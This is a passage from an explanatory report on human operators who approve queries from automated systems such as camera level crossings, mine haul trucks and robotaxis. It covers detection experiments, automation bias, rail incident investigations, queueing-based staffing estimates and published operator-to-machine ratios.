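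Lapses, in which an operator approves a query without looking at it, are harder to reconcile with the finding that sensitivity stays the same. Suppose an operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a neutral cut-off approves one query in five without looking. The miss rate rises from 16 to 33 per cent, and the false-hold rate falls from 16 to 13 per cent. Calculating d′ from those rates gives about 1.6, as if the operator had become worse at telling which queries to approve. If lapses caused most of the misses, the combined experiments should have shown a similar drop. Lapses and a shift in the cut-off may both contribute, in proportions that vary with the task.

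### Attempts to reduce the effect

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes that Wolfe and other researchers tried. They included making people answer more slowly, having two people search together and adding other targets that appeared more often. The only change that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback between longer periods without feedback. It also increased false alarms, as signal detection theory predicts when people lower their criterion without seeing any better.

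The failure of slower answers suggests that a delay on the approval button may not be enough, but some misses have a simpler cause that a delay could address. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" can get into the habit of pressing that button and respond too soon. The Irish operators who noticed someone just as they pressed, or a moment later, may have made this kind of error. A short delay would do little, however, for an operator who has finished looking and seen nothing.

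Other researchers have changed people's rewards or their beliefs about their own mistakes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when all rewards were equal, but prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual pattern and made people too ready to report a cancer. Exaggerating feedback would be risky in a control room, because operators who discovered it might stop believing genuine warnings.

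### Estimates from train drivers and signallers

*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) describes the largest public set of measurements on people detecting obstacles from a train, though it covers drivers rather than remote operators. The data consists of 711 responses by 43 qualified drivers in two German simulators. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a cube and did not have to brake.

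The cleaned data include the drivers' reaction times and their distance from the cube, but not the number of cubes they missed, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from this data. Tagiew and Balaji suggest that the raw recordings or further experiments could supply one.

The reaction times show how much the picture matters. *When Something Is in the Way* (Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the 25 drivers in one of the simulators.

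| Condition | Median reaction time |
|---|---|
| Large cube | 1.45 seconds |
| Small cube | 4.91 seconds |
| High contrast | 2.0 seconds |
| Low contrast | 2.54 seconds |

A slow reaction becomes a miss if the person has to answer sooner. An operator who reacted like these drivers and spent 4.9 seconds on each picture would miss about half of the small cubes. The share would be higher if the drivers overlooked some cubes completely, because the median leaves those out. A crossing operator has an easier task, since a person between the barriers takes up much more of the picture than a small cube 800 metres away.

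Wasle and colleagues also showed videos from the simulator to about 70 people who were not train drivers. Watching a video is closer to a remote operator's job than driving is. Their median times, 4.33 seconds for small cubes and 1.53 seconds for large ones, were close to the professionals', which suggests that driving experience gives little advantage in noticing a plain cube. Experience may help more with real obstacles, where a person has to judge whether something beside the track is about to move onto it.

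Both groups knew that cubes would appear. Most simulator runs lasted about half an hour and contained five to eight cubes, far more obstacles than a driver would meet on a real line. If the prevalence effect applies here, drivers at work would be slower and miss more obstacles.

Accident records avoid this problem, but they don't separate failing to see an obstacle from failing to stop in time. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis from an unnamed European region in which drivers avoided about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility and 12 per cent in all conditions. Many of the drivers in the other 72 per cent may have seen the obstacle but braked too late to stop, so that figure is not a miss rate.

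British reliability values look far more reassuring. The RAIB notes that people carry out typical signalling tasks correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, but that adverse conditions can multiply the chance of an error many times. The values come from Railway Action Reliability Assessment, a method for estimating human error. *Railway action reliability assessment, a railway-specific approach to human error quantification* (Gibson, Mills and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. As an illustration, if the chance of an error were 1 per cent in normal conditions, and a poor picture and time pressure together multiplied it by 10, it would rise to 10 per cent. The tenfold increase is not a published value for camera crossings.

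Even the basic 1 per cent is hard to apply, because it is unclear what counts as an "error" in a confirmation. If it meant a wrong answer, a workstation with 73,000 confirmations a year would produce about 730 wrong answers. If it meant forgetting to inspect the picture, the miss rate would be 1 per cent plus the share of hazards that the operator looked at but did not notice. The laboratory experiments suggest that this share could be much larger than 1 per cent. An operator could therefore be more than 99 per cent reliable at inspecting the picture and still miss 30 per cent of hazards.

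Tagiew and Balaji describe this kind of theoretical analysis as the least realistic way to estimate human error, and safety records as the most realistic. But railway operators rarely publish those records.

For driverless road vehicles, modelling has not yet produced error rates for remote operators. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, adapted a method for analysing control-room crews in other industries to remote operators and the vehicles they assist. They identify conditions that could affect performance, including the number of vehicles per operator, tiredness, network delay, ambiguous scenes and frequent switching between tasks. These conditions are a reasonable guide to what might increase an operator's errors, but the researchers do not estimate by how much. They expect data from working services to help refine operators' roles, though companies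 have so far kept their intervention rates private.

### What incident counts leave out

Incident counts cannot give an error rate without information about successful checks. The RAIU figure of 160 to 200 crossing operations a day at one Irish workstation comes to 58,400 to 73,000 confirmations a year. If someone were trapped in one operation out of 2,000, there would be about 29 to 37 real hazards a year. An operator who missed half of them would produce about 15 to 18 false releases.

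Ireland's camera crossings had 12 known cases in total in just over three years, including Ashfield. Entrapments may be much rarer than 1 in 2,000, operators may catch nearly all of them, or many errors may go unnoticed.

Suppose a workstation handles 73,000 confirmations a year and has one false release. If 1 in 2,000 confirmations involves a hazard, there were about 36 hazards and the operator missed 2.7 per cent of them. If 1 in 20,000 does, there were fewer than four and the operator missed 27 per cent. The incident record is the same in both cases, but the operator in the second case is ten times as likely to miss a trapped person.

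The table shows how much the miss rate for the 12 Irish cases would depend on how many trapped people operators saw in time.

| People seen before the operator confirmed | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 50% |
| 108 | 10% |
| 1,188 | 1% |

A railway could collect that number by logging every refusal. It would also need to check recordings of approvals, as a mine would, because wrong approvals that nobody noticed would make the operators look more accurate than they are.

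Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Entrapments might fall because operators are looking more carefully, or because new warning signs have kept pedestrians off the crossing. In the second case, prevalence (p) falls while the miss rate (m) stays the same, or rises if the prevalence effect applies. The crossing would still be safer overall, because p × m could fall even as m rose.

### When the software and the operator fail on the same picture

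Multiplying the software's error rate by the operator's can give a misleading estimate of how many hazards get past both. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of hazards and sends the operator a query about the other 10 per cent, and that operators miss 10 per cent of hazards in an ordinary test. Multiplying the two error rates gives an estimate of 1 per cent.

This is correct only if the scenes the software fails on are no harder than average for the operator. They usually will be harder if both rely on the same camera, because fog, glare and deep shadow can hide a person in the image.

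In a hypothetical set of 1,000 hazards, 100 appear in poor pictures and 900 in clear ones. The software fails to recognise 80 of those in poor pictures and 20 of those in clear ones, so its overall failure rate is 10 per cent. Operators tested on all 1,000 would miss the same numbers, so their miss rate is also 10 per cent. But they only receive queries about the 100 that the software could not recognise, and 80 of those appear in poor pictures. Operators miss 80 per cent of hazards in poor pictures, so they miss 64 of these 80, and almost none of the 20 in clear pictures. About 64 hazards in 1,000 therefore get past both the software and the operators, instead of the 10 expected from multiplying the two 10 per cent rates.

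The calculation should use the operator's miss rate on scenes the software could not interpret, which is 64 per cent in this example. An operator's average score on ordinary scenes is weak evidence of that rate.

Experiments on repeated searches support the idea that poor visibility makes errors coincide. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people looked for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice. When the letters were clear, a person who missed the T the first time was no more likely than usual to miss it the second time. When the letters varied in contrast on a noisy background, some errors tended to repeat, especially for fainter targets. A second look can therefore correct a random lapse, but is much less useful when the target is barely visible. These experiments tested the same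 person twice, so they don't measure how often software and an operator make the same error, but the same reasoning applies when both rely on the same image.

A different sensor can make the system and the operator less likely to fail in the same situations, as radar did in fog in the Dutch shunting trial, but only if the operator can see what the sensor detected. The STAR robot measures in three dimensions while its operator sees a flat picture, so they could also miss different errors.

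Hazards that the software misses without sending a query must be added to the false releases. If the software in the example also missed 20 hazards this way for every 1,000 it recognised or asked about, the total that got through would rise from about 64 to 84, and better operators could reduce only the 64 false releases.

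## Why do operators approve without checking?

Checking takes time on every query but changes the answer only when the hazard is real, so an operator who stops checking saves work and usually sees nothing go wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, covers automation bias and complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working well. Operators can also learn to stop checking when a machine is usually wrong.

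### False alarms

People who have answered many false alarms tend to respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on this effect, in which 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant.

A monitoring system showed a green light for each container of product that seemed sound and a red light for each that seemed faulty. The students could send a container for rework or let it pass. At the same time, they had to order chemicals, which involved mental arithmetic. Letting a container pass on a red light is like releasing a machine that has stopped for a suspected hazard.

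In every group, the system gave a red light for 80 per cent of faulty containers and 40 per cent of sound ones. Only b, the share of containers that were faulty, differed between groups. The share of red lights that were real was:

0.8b / (0.8b + 0.4(1 − b))

One red light in ten was real when b was about 5 per cent, and nine in ten were when b was 82 per cent, so the same detector can seem almost useless at one site and almost perfect at another. If every red light produced a query, the share of red lights that were real would be the prevalence.

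In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether a red light was real. When only one in ten was real, students responded to about 16 per cent of the lights in the second half of the session. In the three groups where half or fewer were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90 per cent. Ignoring the lights was a sensible way to earn points, because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty and the students had nothing else to go on, but it would be dangerous at a level crossing.

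In the second experiment, another 80 students could open an image that always showed the container's true condition. Checking the image took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and the students checked nearly all the red lights even when nine in ten were false.

False alarms therefore seem to do the most harm when the operator has no good way to check them. An operator with a clear live picture is roughly in the position of the students in the second experiment, while one looking into fog is closer to those in the first. The comparison is limited because the students made only 200 decisions after training, whereas a mine controller may see false alarms for years.

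Making a detector less sensitive is also a risky way to reduce false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, and concluded that systems prone to misses impair performance. The effect could be worse for a remote operator, who receives no query when the system misses something.

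### A machine that is usually right

When a machine is usually right, checking its suggestion seems pointless. The effect of approving a wrong suggestion depends on what the machine suggested. In the second experiment, students whose red lights were correct 90 per cent of the time often sent containers for rework without checking. They responded correctly to 87 per cent of red lights, compared with 98 per cent in the group whose red lights were mostly false. Their extra mistakes were largely unnecessary rework, the equivalent of false holds.

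A misleading green light is more dangerous because it encourages people to release a faulty container. When 2 per cent of green lights were wrong, the students checked almost none of them. When 7 per cent were wrong, they checked about 40 per cent. They noticed the difference, but they had heard a buzzer after each wrong answer in training and the researchers had told them the true error rates. A remote operator usually has neither. The surgical robot STAR gave a similar all-clear when it indicated to its operator that the old stitching plan was still usable.

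In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied an aid's first failure after a run of correct advice. People's accuracy fell much more when the aid gave wrong advice than when it gave none. A query that proposes an answer may therefore be riskier than one that only asks for help. Other people's behaviour can also suggest an answer, as the cars passing the bus in Austin may have done.

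In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people did worse with an automated aid than without it when the aid was less than about 70 per cent reliable. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* suggests that this is not a sharp limit. People with an alarm that was only 68.75 per cent reliable still monitored better than people with none, but this took more attention and they did relatively worse on another task.

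A detector can score well above the 70 per cent mark and still send mostly false queries. Suppose one scene in 1,000 hides a hazard, and the detector judges 99 per cent of both hazardous and harmless scenes correctly. Only about 9 per cent of its queries will concern real hazards.

Some experiments have found that people rely too little on automation, the opposite of automation bias. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people had an aid with a d′ of 3, which also estimated how certain it was. They used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, also note that operators often underuse alarm systems, and suggest overconfidence or distrust as reasons. These results may differ from findings of automation bias because people who are already judging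 each signal save little effort by deferring, while operators who would have to stop other work to check save much more.

### Divided attention

Parasuraman and Manzey found that operators become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The fourth experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. They gave 60 students an extra job, opening and closing valves in a set order to change the plant's coolant. The image was as accurate and as easy to open as before.

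When nine in ten red lights were false, the busier students ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90 per cent. The cry-wolf effect had returned even though the students could still check. They also became less careful about green lights. When 7 per cent of green lights were wrong, the students checked about 9 per cent of all green lights, compared with 40 per cent in the second experiment.

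Making the check longer had much less effect. In the third experiment, which also had 60 students, a full check took about 14 seconds instead of eight. Students checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern across the groups was the same. With only 12 students in each group, the experiment could have missed small differences. Still, the results suggest that removing an operator's competing task may increase checking more than shortening each check by a few seconds.

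This matters for mine controllers, who often handle several demands at once, but it cannot explain the two-second approval at Ashfield, which happened on a quiet afternoon.

### Pressure to keep things moving

People notice when a check delays a train or leaves an excavator idle, but they notice a skipped check only if something goes wrong. The chemical plant experiments give an idea of how much checking slows work. In the three groups where half or fewer of the red lights were real, students without access to the image placed about 75 correct orders per session block, while those with access placed about 61, nearly a fifth fewer.

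The points system makes it possible to estimate when a check was worth this cost. A correct order earned 1.5 points, and at the first experiment's rate students placed one about every ten seconds. An eight-second check therefore cost a little over one point. A right answer about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so correcting a mistake was worth four. If a share q of red lights was real, and the student would otherwise have given the likelier answer, a check gained on average:

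4 × min(q, 1 − q)

At q = 0.5 this is two points, well above the cost of checking. At q = 0.1 it is only 0.4 points, so checking lost the students money, but they still checked. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking" and suggest that people may find it worse to ignore a real alarm than to respond to a false one, even when the penalties are equal.

This is encouraging, but the students did not have to deal with late trains or a supervisor asking about delays. British signallers know that a slow check can make a train brake. The experiments did not test whether people would keep checking under this kind of pressure, so the evidence that such pressure causes rubber-stamping comes mainly from accident investigations and what operators say about their work.

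The organisation and the operator also have different incentives. For the organisation, a check is worth making even when hazards are very rare, because a human life is at stake. But checking delays the operator on every query, and the operator may never see a life lost.

### When a check becomes a hand movement

Operators who have answered the same request many times can give the usual answer before they have used what they know. RAIB's *Near miss at Dock Lane level crossing* (2017) describes a likely example. On 14 June 2016, a car driver telephoned the signaller at Saxmundham, in Suffolk, for permission to use a crossing with gates that road users open themselves. The signaller gave permission, and a train passed while the driver's passenger was opening the gates.

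The signaller had known before the call that the train was close to Dock Lane, and he realised his mistake immediately afterwards. The RAIB thought he might have given an automatic response, partly because the call was familiar and partly because of mental fatigue from keeping track of trains with limited information. The caller had also volunteered everything the signaller needed, so the signaller did not take the lead in the conversation. Having to ask the questions himself might have interrupted the routine.

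Signallers at Saxmundham received so many of these calls that the investigators considered an eventual error highly likely. The same answer would have been safe for most of the earlier calls, so until that afternoon the signaller's habit would have looked like competence.

Laboratory sessions are too short to show habits of this kind forming. In the second chemical plant experiment, students ignored fewer red lights in the second 13-minute block than in the first. This suggests that half an hour of repetition doesn't make people less careful, but the effect of several years remains unknown from this experiment. The students also had to open and interpret an image to check a container, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than saying yes on the telephone.

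### The Helpston bypass

Operators can also get into the habit of overriding a safeguard. RAIB's *Near miss at Helpston manually controlled barrier level crossing, 21 October 2025* (2026) describes a six-track crossing near Peterborough. The crossing is directly outside the signal box, and the signaller checks it through the windows rather than by camera.

The interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements, lets the signaller raise the barriers by hand only if it registers the crossing as clear of trains and no route is set over it for an approaching one. A plunger called a sealed release bypasses this protection. It sits in a hole behind a paper seal, and the signaller has to press it at the same time as the button that raises the barriers. The Rule Book allows this when the barriers are locked down because of a broken-down train or a fault in a track circuit, which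 detects trains. The driver must have confirmed that the train will not move, and the signaller must make sure that the line is clear.

On the morning of the incident, the signaller lowered the barriers for two passenger trains and a freight train. After both passenger trains had passed, the signaller, who had forgotten the freight train, tried to raise the barriers at 08:16:04, but the interlocking kept them down. The signaller had recently dealt with a real barrier failure, assumed this was another, and used the sealed release three seconds later. The signaller had looked right, towards the main line, but not left, where the freight train was coming from.

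The barriers rose while the train was on the crossing because a safeguard that was working correctly had been overruled. A waiting car began to move. When the signaller looked left and saw the train, they immediately ordered the barriers down again. Nobody was hurt.

Signalling data showed 183 uses of the plunger in about eight months, almost all by the same signaller. That is roughly five a week, but the signaller often pressed it several times to raise the barriers once, so there were fewer separate occasions. The total does not show how many uses put anyone in danger.

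The practice had begun as a workaround during closures for engineering work, when engineering trains and machines still passed over the crossing or worked near it. Witnesses told the RAIB that the only other way to raise the barriers afterwards was to pump each one by hand, which did not operate the road lights or alarms. The sealed release may have seemed easier and safer. The signaller had learned in training to use it during these closures, but did not clearly understand when the rules allowed it.

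The local instructions did not mention the practice, and managers did not know about it. The paper seal should have made each use of the plunger noticeable, but someone had broken it on 4 July and nobody had reported it for repair. For more than three months, the signaller could press the plunger without breaking anything. Network Rail's checks on working practices did not detect the problem, although the signalling system was recording the presses. On the day, the signaller's manager was observing in the signal box and may have distracted the signaller.

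### What training and experience can change

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Training can still be useful for other errors. At Helpston, the signaller misunderstood a rule, which better training could have corrected. The signaller at Saxmundham had all the facts and still gave the wrong answer, so explaining the procedure again would probably have helped little.

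Experiencing a failure makes operators more careful than hearing that one might happen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid miss alarms during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen the misses monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, in which a person fails to act because no alarm has sounded.

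However, they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. What they learned about one function of the aid did not carry over to another. An operator who has seen software miss a pedestrian may learn to watch for missed hazards but be no more suspicious when it reports that a road is clear. Training would need to include wrong suggestions as well as missed hazards, though an experiment with 24 people is a small basis for designing a course.

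Past faults can also lead operators to distrust the equipment in general, which can result in a false release. At Helpston, a recent barrier failure made a correctly locked barrier look like another fault. Operators need to learn how to distinguish a fault from a real warning.

Manzey and colleagues recommend replacing individual judgement with binding instructions when people cannot check an alarm and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Their example is airliner crews, who normally have to follow alerts from the system that prevents collisions with other aircraft. Network Rail's rule for a frozen crossing screen also leaves nothing to the signaller's judgement.

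### Skill or neglect?

A quick approval can still be a careful one. An experienced operator may recognise an empty crossing at a glance, and a high approval rate is correct when most queries are false alarms.

The chemical plant experiments show that an approval rate is a poor measure of whether operators are checking. When one red light in ten was real, students who could not check let about 84 per cent of red-lit containers pass in their second block. Students who could check looked at nearly all of them, and would have passed 90 per cent if they had answered perfectly. A manager who took a high approval rate as a sign of rubber-stamping would have suspected the students who checked.

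A quick approval is ambiguous too, because it can come from skill or from expecting a harmless scene. In *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, Rieger, Koob and colleagues used drift diffusion modelling to separate the mental processes behind people's answers to alarms. In this model, evidence builds up, with random variation, until it reaches one of two limits, which here would be "hold" and "release". Skill makes the evidence build up faster, and expecting a harmless scene moves the starting point closer to "release".

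The table gives a worked example with three imaginary operators. The limits are 2 units apart, and the random variation has a variance of 1 per second. Evidence builds up at 2.8 units a second for the expert and 1 unit a second for the other two. The operator who expects harmless scenes starts 0.4 units from "release", while the others start halfway between the limits.

| Operator | Average decision time, harmless query | Hazards missed | Harmless queries held |
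|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.76 seconds | 12% | 12% |
| Expert | 0.35 seconds | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Expects harmless scenes | 0.35 seconds | 44% | 2% |

These times exclude taking in the picture and pressing the button. The expert and the operator who expects harmless scenes approve ordinary queries equally fast, but the second operator misses more than 100 times as many hazards. Refusal times would distinguish them, because the expert also takes 0.35 seconds to refuse, while the other operator needs about a second to overcome the expectation. Someone who rubber-stamps gathers no evidence, so they would approve hazardous and harmless scenes at the same rate.

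The most direct evidence of whether an operator is checking is how they respond to a real hazard, but real hazards are rare. Response times on ordinary queries are weaker evidence. An operator who is looking at the pictures should take longer on difficult ones, as the train drivers in the German simulators did for small cubes. Identical times for a bright, empty crossing and a dark, cluttered one would be suspicious, though they would not prove neglect.

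Records of what the operator opened can also help show whether they checked. The students had to click to see the image, so the researchers knew when they had checked. A crossing picture appears automatically, so the record of a button press cannot show whether anyone looked at it. Even a record of looking would not always show whether the operator checked properly. At Helpston, the signaller looked before overriding the interlocking, but only in one direction.

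## How many machines can one operator answer for?

A careful check takes time, and the more machines an operator answers for, the less time each one gets. The usual measure of this load is utilisation, the share of an operator's time taken up by answering queries:

utilisation = machines × queries per machine per hour × seconds per answer ÷ 3,600 ÷ operators

In an invented example, one mine controller answers for 30 trucks. Each truck sends two queries an hour, and each check takes 45 seconds. The controller therefore spends 2,700 of every 3,600 seconds answering queries, a utilisation of 75 per cent.

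That leaves a quarter of each hour free, but the trucks don't take turns to stop. The simplest queue model assumes that queries arrive at random and that answer times vary widely (they follow an exponential distribution). With one operator, the mean wait before a check begins is:

utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × seconds per answer

For the 30 trucks this is 3 × 45, or 135 seconds. The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast.

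| Trucks | Utilisation | Mean wait before the check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 15 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 30 | 75% | 135 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 405 seconds |
| 38 | 95% | 855 seconds |

If a mine with 30 trucks added six more, the wait would triple, even though the controller would still have six free minutes in every hour.

### Why short staffing rewards short checks

The mine could shorten the wait by adding a second operator or by letting the first one check less. The table compares these options for the same 30 trucks.

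| | Utilisation | Mean wait | Total time a truck stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, 45-second check | 75% | 135 seconds | 180 seconds |
| One operator, 20-second check | 33% | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Two operators, 45-second check | 38% | 7 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Two operators, 20-second check | 17% | Under 1 second | About 21 seconds |

If a lone operator takes 25 seconds off each check, each truck's stop is 150 seconds shorter, because the wait in the queue shrinks too. At 60 queries an hour, that saves two and a half hours of truck time for each hour the operator works. In a mine, though, the operator might save those 25 seconds by skipping the radio call to someone who can see the road.

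With two operators, the same cut saves only about 32 seconds per stop. Adding the second operator therefore shortens the queue and removes most of the incentive to rush.

The model is crude. If every check took exactly 45 seconds, the lone operator's mean wait would halve to about 68 seconds. A stopped truck also sends no further queries, and allowing for that alone cuts the wait from 135 seconds to about 82. But the model leaves out the controller's other work. If radio and telephone calls took up another 15 per cent of the hour, the controller would be busy 90 per cent of the time.

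Sharing operators between sites also shortens waits. If two such mines, each with 30 trucks and one controller, let either controller answer questions from any truck, the mean wait falls from 135 seconds to about 58 with no extra staff. Waymo pools its operators in this way. However, the operator who answers may not know the site.

### When many machines stop at once

The model's most serious flaw is its assumption that machines stop independently. A storm or a network failure can stop all of them together. If all 30 trucks sent a query at once, the last would wait almost 22 minutes for a lone operator taking 45 seconds per check. If nothing else happened in that hour, utilisation would be only 37.5 per cent, which looks like a comfortable workload.

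*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning manual tasks, estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It too cautions that these averages give no upper limit for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Waymo's remote operators became slow to answer its robotaxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an operator's confirmation and wait for it before proceeding. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some signals were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, queries rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. The company suspended its service at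 about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. These include stops in ordinary congestion, so the number waiting for an operator is unknown. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

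Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the confirmation procedure dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Those outages were poor evidence of how the procedure would work with a larger fleet in a larger blackout. Neither of Waymo's accounts covers how accurate the operators' answers were during the backlog, when the pressure to approve quickly was presumably greatest.

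The order in which an operator answers queries can matter as well as the speed. Stanford CIS, an internet research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who answers queries in order of arrival may release a car that cannot move because the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in queries about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of queries. Marking a region solves the staffing problem by removing checks, which may be reasonable if the cars recognise dark signals as reliably as the company claims. But a wrongly marked region would affect every car in it, rather than the single car affected by a wrong answer.

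Zoox limits the load more directly. In its letter to Markey, published in the same collection as Interiano's, Zoox says it monitors how busy operators are across its centres in real time. If necessary, it brings in more operators, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Withdrawing vehicles works best before the rush, because those already on the road can still send queries.

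Some designs create bursts of requests on purpose. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses "look-ahead assistance", in which a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its current state to a remote centre and asks for help. A simulation generates several possible futures from that state and sends them to a pool of operators. Each operator advises on one, and the car uses the advice that fits what then happens. Sending the same scenario to several operators can also improve accuracy. As a result, a single car can occupy many operators at once.

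Daw and colleagues model the queue as a reservoir that fills in sudden jumps and drains at a limited rate, and work out staffing from how often it overflows. They study what happens as the batches and the number of operators grow together. Sharing controllers helped the two mines because their trucks stopped at different times, but if an outage stopped all 60 trucks, two shared controllers would need as long to clear them as two separate ones. Daw and colleagues still conclude that remote centres are substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

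### Fan-out and neglect time

Robotics researchers usually put the staffing question in terms of fan-out, the number of robots one person can serve. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and on interaction time, which is how long the person spends on it each time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on swarms of military robots, gives the formula:

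fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Each truck in the invented mine needs 45 seconds of attention every 30 minutes, so the fan-out is 1,800 ÷ 45, or 40 trucks. Utilisation is the number of trucks divided by the fan-out, which for 30 trucks is 30 ÷ 40, or 75 per cent, as before. A controller assigned 40 trucks would be busy all the time, which works only if the trucks stop in perfect rotation.

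Another weakness of fan-out as a guide to safety is that it rises as checks get shorter. An operator who approved every query within two seconds would have a fan-out of 900. Fan-out is meaningful only if the interaction time is long enough for a proper check.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) lists several meanings of neglect tolerance, including the time until performance falls below expectation and the time a machine runs without human intervention. These two times can differ greatly for a machine that stops to ask a question. A truck may run for half an hour without help, but once it stops, it does no work until someone answers.

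*FleetScape* (2026) illustrates the method. Its pilot studies found that a drone operator needed about 5 seconds to deal with a take-off after charging, 38 seconds to take manual control after a warning and 51 seconds to replan a route. Each drone needed one of these interactions about every 263 seconds. About half were take-offs, so the average interaction lasted between 22 and 28 seconds, which implies a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones. A fleet that needed fewer take-offs and more replanning would have a lower fan-out, even if each drone needed attention just as often.

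### Experiments with several machines

The measured number of robots one operator can handle, called the fan-out, varies with the task. In a simulated search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), the fan-out was 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for robots that could not. Each robot that could not plan would take up about 60 per cent of an operator's time, so one person could not fully attend to two. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises an older study by Olsen and Wood, in which people directed simulated robots to search for targets. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood thought the number depended heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots.

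*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested how robots perform when they share an operator. The robots pushed objects aside to reach a target, and one person guided them either individually or four at a time. With a limit of five minutes per scene, 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time individually, but at most 25 minutes in groups of four. The grouped robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often, though with only ten grouped runs, how much worse they did is uncertain.

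*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to robotaxi assistance. In it, 23 people guided simulated cars through roadworks, with one to four cars requesting help at once. Participants had 120 seconds to get all the cars through. They used three methods in turn: choosing among paths the system offered, placing a series of points, and drawing the route with the mouse.

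At the normal zoom level, each car needed at least three inputs if participants chose among paths, seven if they used points and ten if they drew routes. With four cars, participants therefore had about 10 seconds per input when choosing among paths and 3 seconds when drawing routes. They preferred choosing among paths and resolved the fewest requests when drawing routes.

Colley and colleagues conclude that people can handle several requests at once but perform worse when they do. The software allowed up to seven cars, but the researchers stopped at four because that was already highly demanding in pilot tests. A yes-or-no confirmation is quicker than guiding a car, so an operator could probably handle more of them. But in the method that saved the most work, the system proposed the answers, which leaves more room for automation bias. The experiment did not test whether participants would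 notice a dangerous proposal.

Driving a vehicle remotely takes far more of a person's time than advising it. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that losses from waiting and delay rose steeply when there were fewer than 0.6 operators per truck, which is more than about 1.7 trucks per operator. Each operator could drive more trucks when the gaps between trips were longer. Because these operators drove the trucks remotely, the result doesn't show how many trucks a person could handle by only confirming the system's questions.

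### What the published ratios count

The ratios in the table come from sources described earlier: Burgess-Limerick and colleagues for the mines, the Irish accident investigators for the crossings and Waymo for the robotaxis. The machines need attention at very different rates, so the ratios are not a ranking.

| Machines | Number per operator | What the number counts | How often each needs a person |
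|---|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks | About 25 | One controller's account | Not published |
| Semi-autonomous dozers | Up to 4 | Maximum for one operator | At least every 12 passes |
| Underground loaders at Northparkes | 3 | Number the crews settled on | Every bucket |
| Irish camera crossings | 13 to 17 | Crossings at one desk | Every train, roughly 10 times a day |
| Waymo robotaxis, February 2026 | About 43 | Whole fleet divided by all operators on duty | Not published |

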